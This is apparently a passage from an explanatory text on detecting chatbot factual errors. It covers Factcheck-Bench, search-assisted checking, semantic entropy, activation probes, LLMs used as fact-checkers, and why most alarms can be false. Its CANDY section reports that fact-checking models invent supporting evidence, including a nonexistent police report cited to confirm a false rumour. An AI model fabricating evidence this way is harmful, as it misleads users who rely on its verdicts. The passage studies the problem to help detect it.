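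A system that checks a chatbot's answer has to do this preparation itself. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into eight steps. Like SAFE, its system splits the answer into self-contained claims and picks those worth checking. It then retrieves evidence, determines whether each passage supports the claim, decides which claims need correcting, corrects them and reassembles the answer.

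Ten annotators fact-checked 94 ChatGPT answers, mostly chosen because they were likely to contain errors. Even with software that suggested claims and evidence, a typical answer took 15 to 30 minutes to check. The annotators' labels were then used to test automatic checkers. The best one, GPT-4 with Google search, caught 80% of the false claims, but only 52% of the claims it flagged as false were actually false. The commercial search tool Perplexity caught 76%, and 40% of the claims it flagged were false. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) later combined these answers with three other labelled datasets, but it scores only the final verdict, so it can't show which step went wrong.

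### When the evidence is missing or misleading

Retrieval was a major weakness in Factcheck-Bench. For 222 of the 661 claims, the annotators couldn't reach a verdict from the passages the software had found and had to search for themselves. Of these, 125 were true but little known, 76 were false, and 21 remained undecided. More than half of the retrieved passages were irrelevant. Many false claims probably fall into data voids.

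Local news is similarly hard to check. Without search, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a wrong reason or no verdict for 80% of the local claims and 39% of the national claims from news stories it had invented. Yao and colleagues then gave it Google results for all 697 claims.

| GPT-4o's verdict | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 69% |
| Right, but for a wrong reason | 1% | 2% |
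| Wrong | 5% | 13% |
| None | 45% | 16% |

Search helped GPT-4o reach many more right verdicts, but it also nearly tripled the wrong ones. The number of true claims it rejected rose from 4 to 24 out of 165. Yao and colleagues trace 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results. GPT-4o also gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search found nothing. Most of these verdicts were right, probably because the lack of results led it to guess "false" and most claims in the test were false. Most claims in a chatbot's ordinary answers are true, so guessing "false" there would produce false alarms.

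### How much context should the checker see?

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change their meaning. Wang and colleagues cite an answer about Canada that says Elizabeth II "is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms". Taken alone, the claim no longer shows that the 15 exclude Canada. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't catch a recipe whose steps are all correct but in the wrong order.

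Giving the checker the whole answer can cause a different problem. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to 85 questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Six models then checked the claims that evidence could settle or bear on. One open model, LLM-jp-4, called 54% of claims supported when it was given each claim with the relevant passage. This rose to 93% when it was also given the question and the full answer, even though it was instructed to judge only the one claim. It seems to have treated the chatbot's answer as evidence for the claims in it. All four open models had this problem, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

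All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. One chatbot, asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, wrongly replied that there is normally a fee. That mistake matters far more than one in a side remark about the number to dial. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but it judged 77% of the side details correctly and only 67% of the direct answers. For GPT-5.1 the gap was four points, which could be due to chance. Since side details outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, an overall score mostly measures accuracy on side details, which users care about less.

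### Long research reports

Some chatbots can now write long research reports from many sources, and standard checkers do badly on these. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested four such checkers, including SAFE, on 621 claims from reports on subjects such as public health and environmental engineering. The checkers' accuracy ranged from 52% to 59%. About 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have done at least as well.

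These checkers compare a claim with short search excerpts and tend to reject it when no excerpt confirms it. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues built a checker that reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. It was right 83% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5. These scores may be too high, because experts had revised the answer key partly by reviewing this checker's verdicts.

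Doctoral-level specialists worked on reports in their own fields, where researchers had hidden 143 test claims among the others, 120 of them with planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the verdicts and reasons of increasingly capable checkers.

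The document-reading checker also agreed with 82% of Factcheck-Bench's labels. When Huang and colleagues had people re-examine the disagreements, the checker's estimated accuracy rose to 93%, because many of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. But re-examining only the disagreements would miss any claims that both the checker and the original annotators got wrong.

Automated checking at this depth costs about $1.16 per claim, while Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for human checking. The answers in their study contained 11 claims on average, so one answer would cost roughly $13 to check by machine and $85 by hand. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the automated cost to $0.21 per claim but reduces accuracy to 76%.

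None of these systems looks for what an answer leaves out, so the half-told account of the supplement trial would pass.

### Asking the same question ten times

Some methods designed for language models need no outside evidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

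A language model first sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2,

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If all ten answers differ, H is 2.30. If all ten agree, H is 0, even if they are all wrong.

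Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an AUROC of 0.79, meaning that, given one wrong answer and one right answer, it rated the wrong one as more uncertain 79% of the time. A simpler measure that treats every change of wording as a new answer scored 0.69. The method can also raise false alarms. For example, one model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the software counted these as different answers.

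Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions from its training data. They call the arbitrary errors it can catch "confabulations", which is almost the opposite of how Kim and colleagues use the word. Consistent errors are common. When Kalai and colleagues made models abstain if two answers disagreed, many wrong answers remained. Comparing ten answers would expose more errors than comparing two, but generating them would take five times as much computation.

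For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the original model those questions several times. This still can't reveal omissions, because the questions cover only what the model wrote.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for signs of error in a model's internal activity. The simplest kind takes the numbers that represent the text at one layer of the model, multiplies each by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability that the answer is false. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes probes that make this estimate before the model writes an answer and others that make it afterwards.

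In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and one that also slightly modified the model had 0.90. A version of semantic entropy adapted for long answers had 0.71. The simple probe also needs far less computation, because it uses activity that the model produces anyway.

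The researchers trained the probes on details that Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled as true or invented after searching the web for each one. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the correct details. The probes therefore learned from imperfect labels, which also make their scores on similarly labelled answers uncertain.

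In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues built a small classifier that also found usable warning signals inside models. These signals may fail when a model has learned something false, as when Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

Outsiders can't read the internal activity of a closed model such as ChatGPT. However, Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model could detect invented details in text from other models. An outsider might therefore be able to run a chatbot's answer through an open model and use a probe on the open model's internal activity.

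### Language models as fact-checkers

Another way to check a claim is to ask a language model whether it is true. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* tested five models this way on 61,514 claims from published fact-checks in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but declined to judge 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure must exclude those, so GPT-4o was right on about 42% of all the claims and wrong on 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, declined only 10% and was 63% accurate. If its accuracy was measured the same way, it was right on 56% of all the claims, more than GPT-4o, but wrong on 33%, more than twice GPT-4o's share.

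Accuracy varied considerably between languages and topics. All five models also misjudged claims worded as facts more often than claims worded as opinions. This could be a problem for checking chatbots, which usually state things as facts.

Fact-checking models can hallucinate too. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 20,000 Chinese claims, and the best one, GPT-4o, averaged 76% accuracy. About a third of the 4,891 flawed explanations they classified contained invented support, the most common fault. In one case, a model confirmed a false rumour that a butcher had killed 12 people, citing a police report that didn't exist. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) also complained that models invent arguments and web addresses. People in the *CANDY* study still judged claims faster and more accurately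 with a model's help.

Newer models still depend heavily on evidence. In the Japanese study, Niwa and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the three possible verdicts. Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. Given the decisive passage, they scored 0.77 and 0.75. When they had to find it among up to ten pages, both scored about 0.70, while the four open models scored between 0.46 and 0.62. The researchers had already collected the pages and made sure the decisive passage was included, so a checker that has to do its own searching would probably do worse.

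### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker adds little if it makes the same errors as the chatbot. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 each check claims from both models' news stories. The table shows the share of each checker's verdicts that were wrong, leaving out claims it didn't judge.

| Checker | Claims from GPT-4o's stories | Claims from GLM's stories |
|---|---|---|
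| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| GLM-4 | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Each model made about twice as many mistakes when checking its own claims as the other model made when checking the same claims. We would expect this if a model is more likely to judge a false claim true when it made the claim itself. The evidence is limited, because the percentages come from only 9 to 33 wrong verdicts each and the two models declined to judge different claims.

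A checker that shares a chatbot's misconceptions can be much less useful than its test scores suggest. Suppose a chatbot makes 50 false claims and a checker normally misses 20% of false claims, or 10 of the 50. If 20 of the claims come from a misconception the checker shares, it will miss all 20 and 20% of the other 30, for a total of 26. Using a model from another company as the checker may reduce the overlap.

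### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and a detector flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It would flag 40 false claims and 95 true ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
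| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or 30%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of claims that are false, r is the share of false claims the detector finds, and f is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. If 20% of the claims were false, 67% of the same detector's alarms would be right. If only 1% were false, as in OpenAI's late-2025 figures for its reasoning models, about 7% would be. The alarms become less trustworthy as chatbots improve.

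When fewer claims are false, a larger share of the claims a checker flags are actually true. In Factcheck-Bench, about 19% of the claims were false, and the best checker was right about 52% of the claims it flagged as false. Those figures imply that it flagged about 17% of the true claims. If only 5% of the claims had been false, it would have been right about roughly 20% of the claims it flagged.

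Overall accuracy can hide the problem. The detector in the table judges 895 of 1,000 claims correctly, but one that approved every claim would judge 950 correctly. Rahman and colleagues warn that common measures can mislead when one label is much more frequent than the other. Users would still notice the false alarms. If the detector's mistakes were independent, about 65% of ten-claim answers with no errors would carry at least one warning (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and users might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

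The same detector could still save a human checker a lot of work. A person could find 40 of the 50 errors by reading only the 135 flagged claims. The error rate among the claims the detector cleared would be 1.2% instead of 5%. Warnings shown directly to users would need a much better detector. It would have to clear about 99.5% of the true claims, while still finding 80% of the false ones, for 90% of its warnings to be right.

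A second detector could also recheck the flagged claims. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm 32 of the 40 real errors and about 10 of the 95 false alarms, so 77% of the claims still flagged would be real errors. But if the same web page misled both detectors, the second would repeat the first one's mistake.
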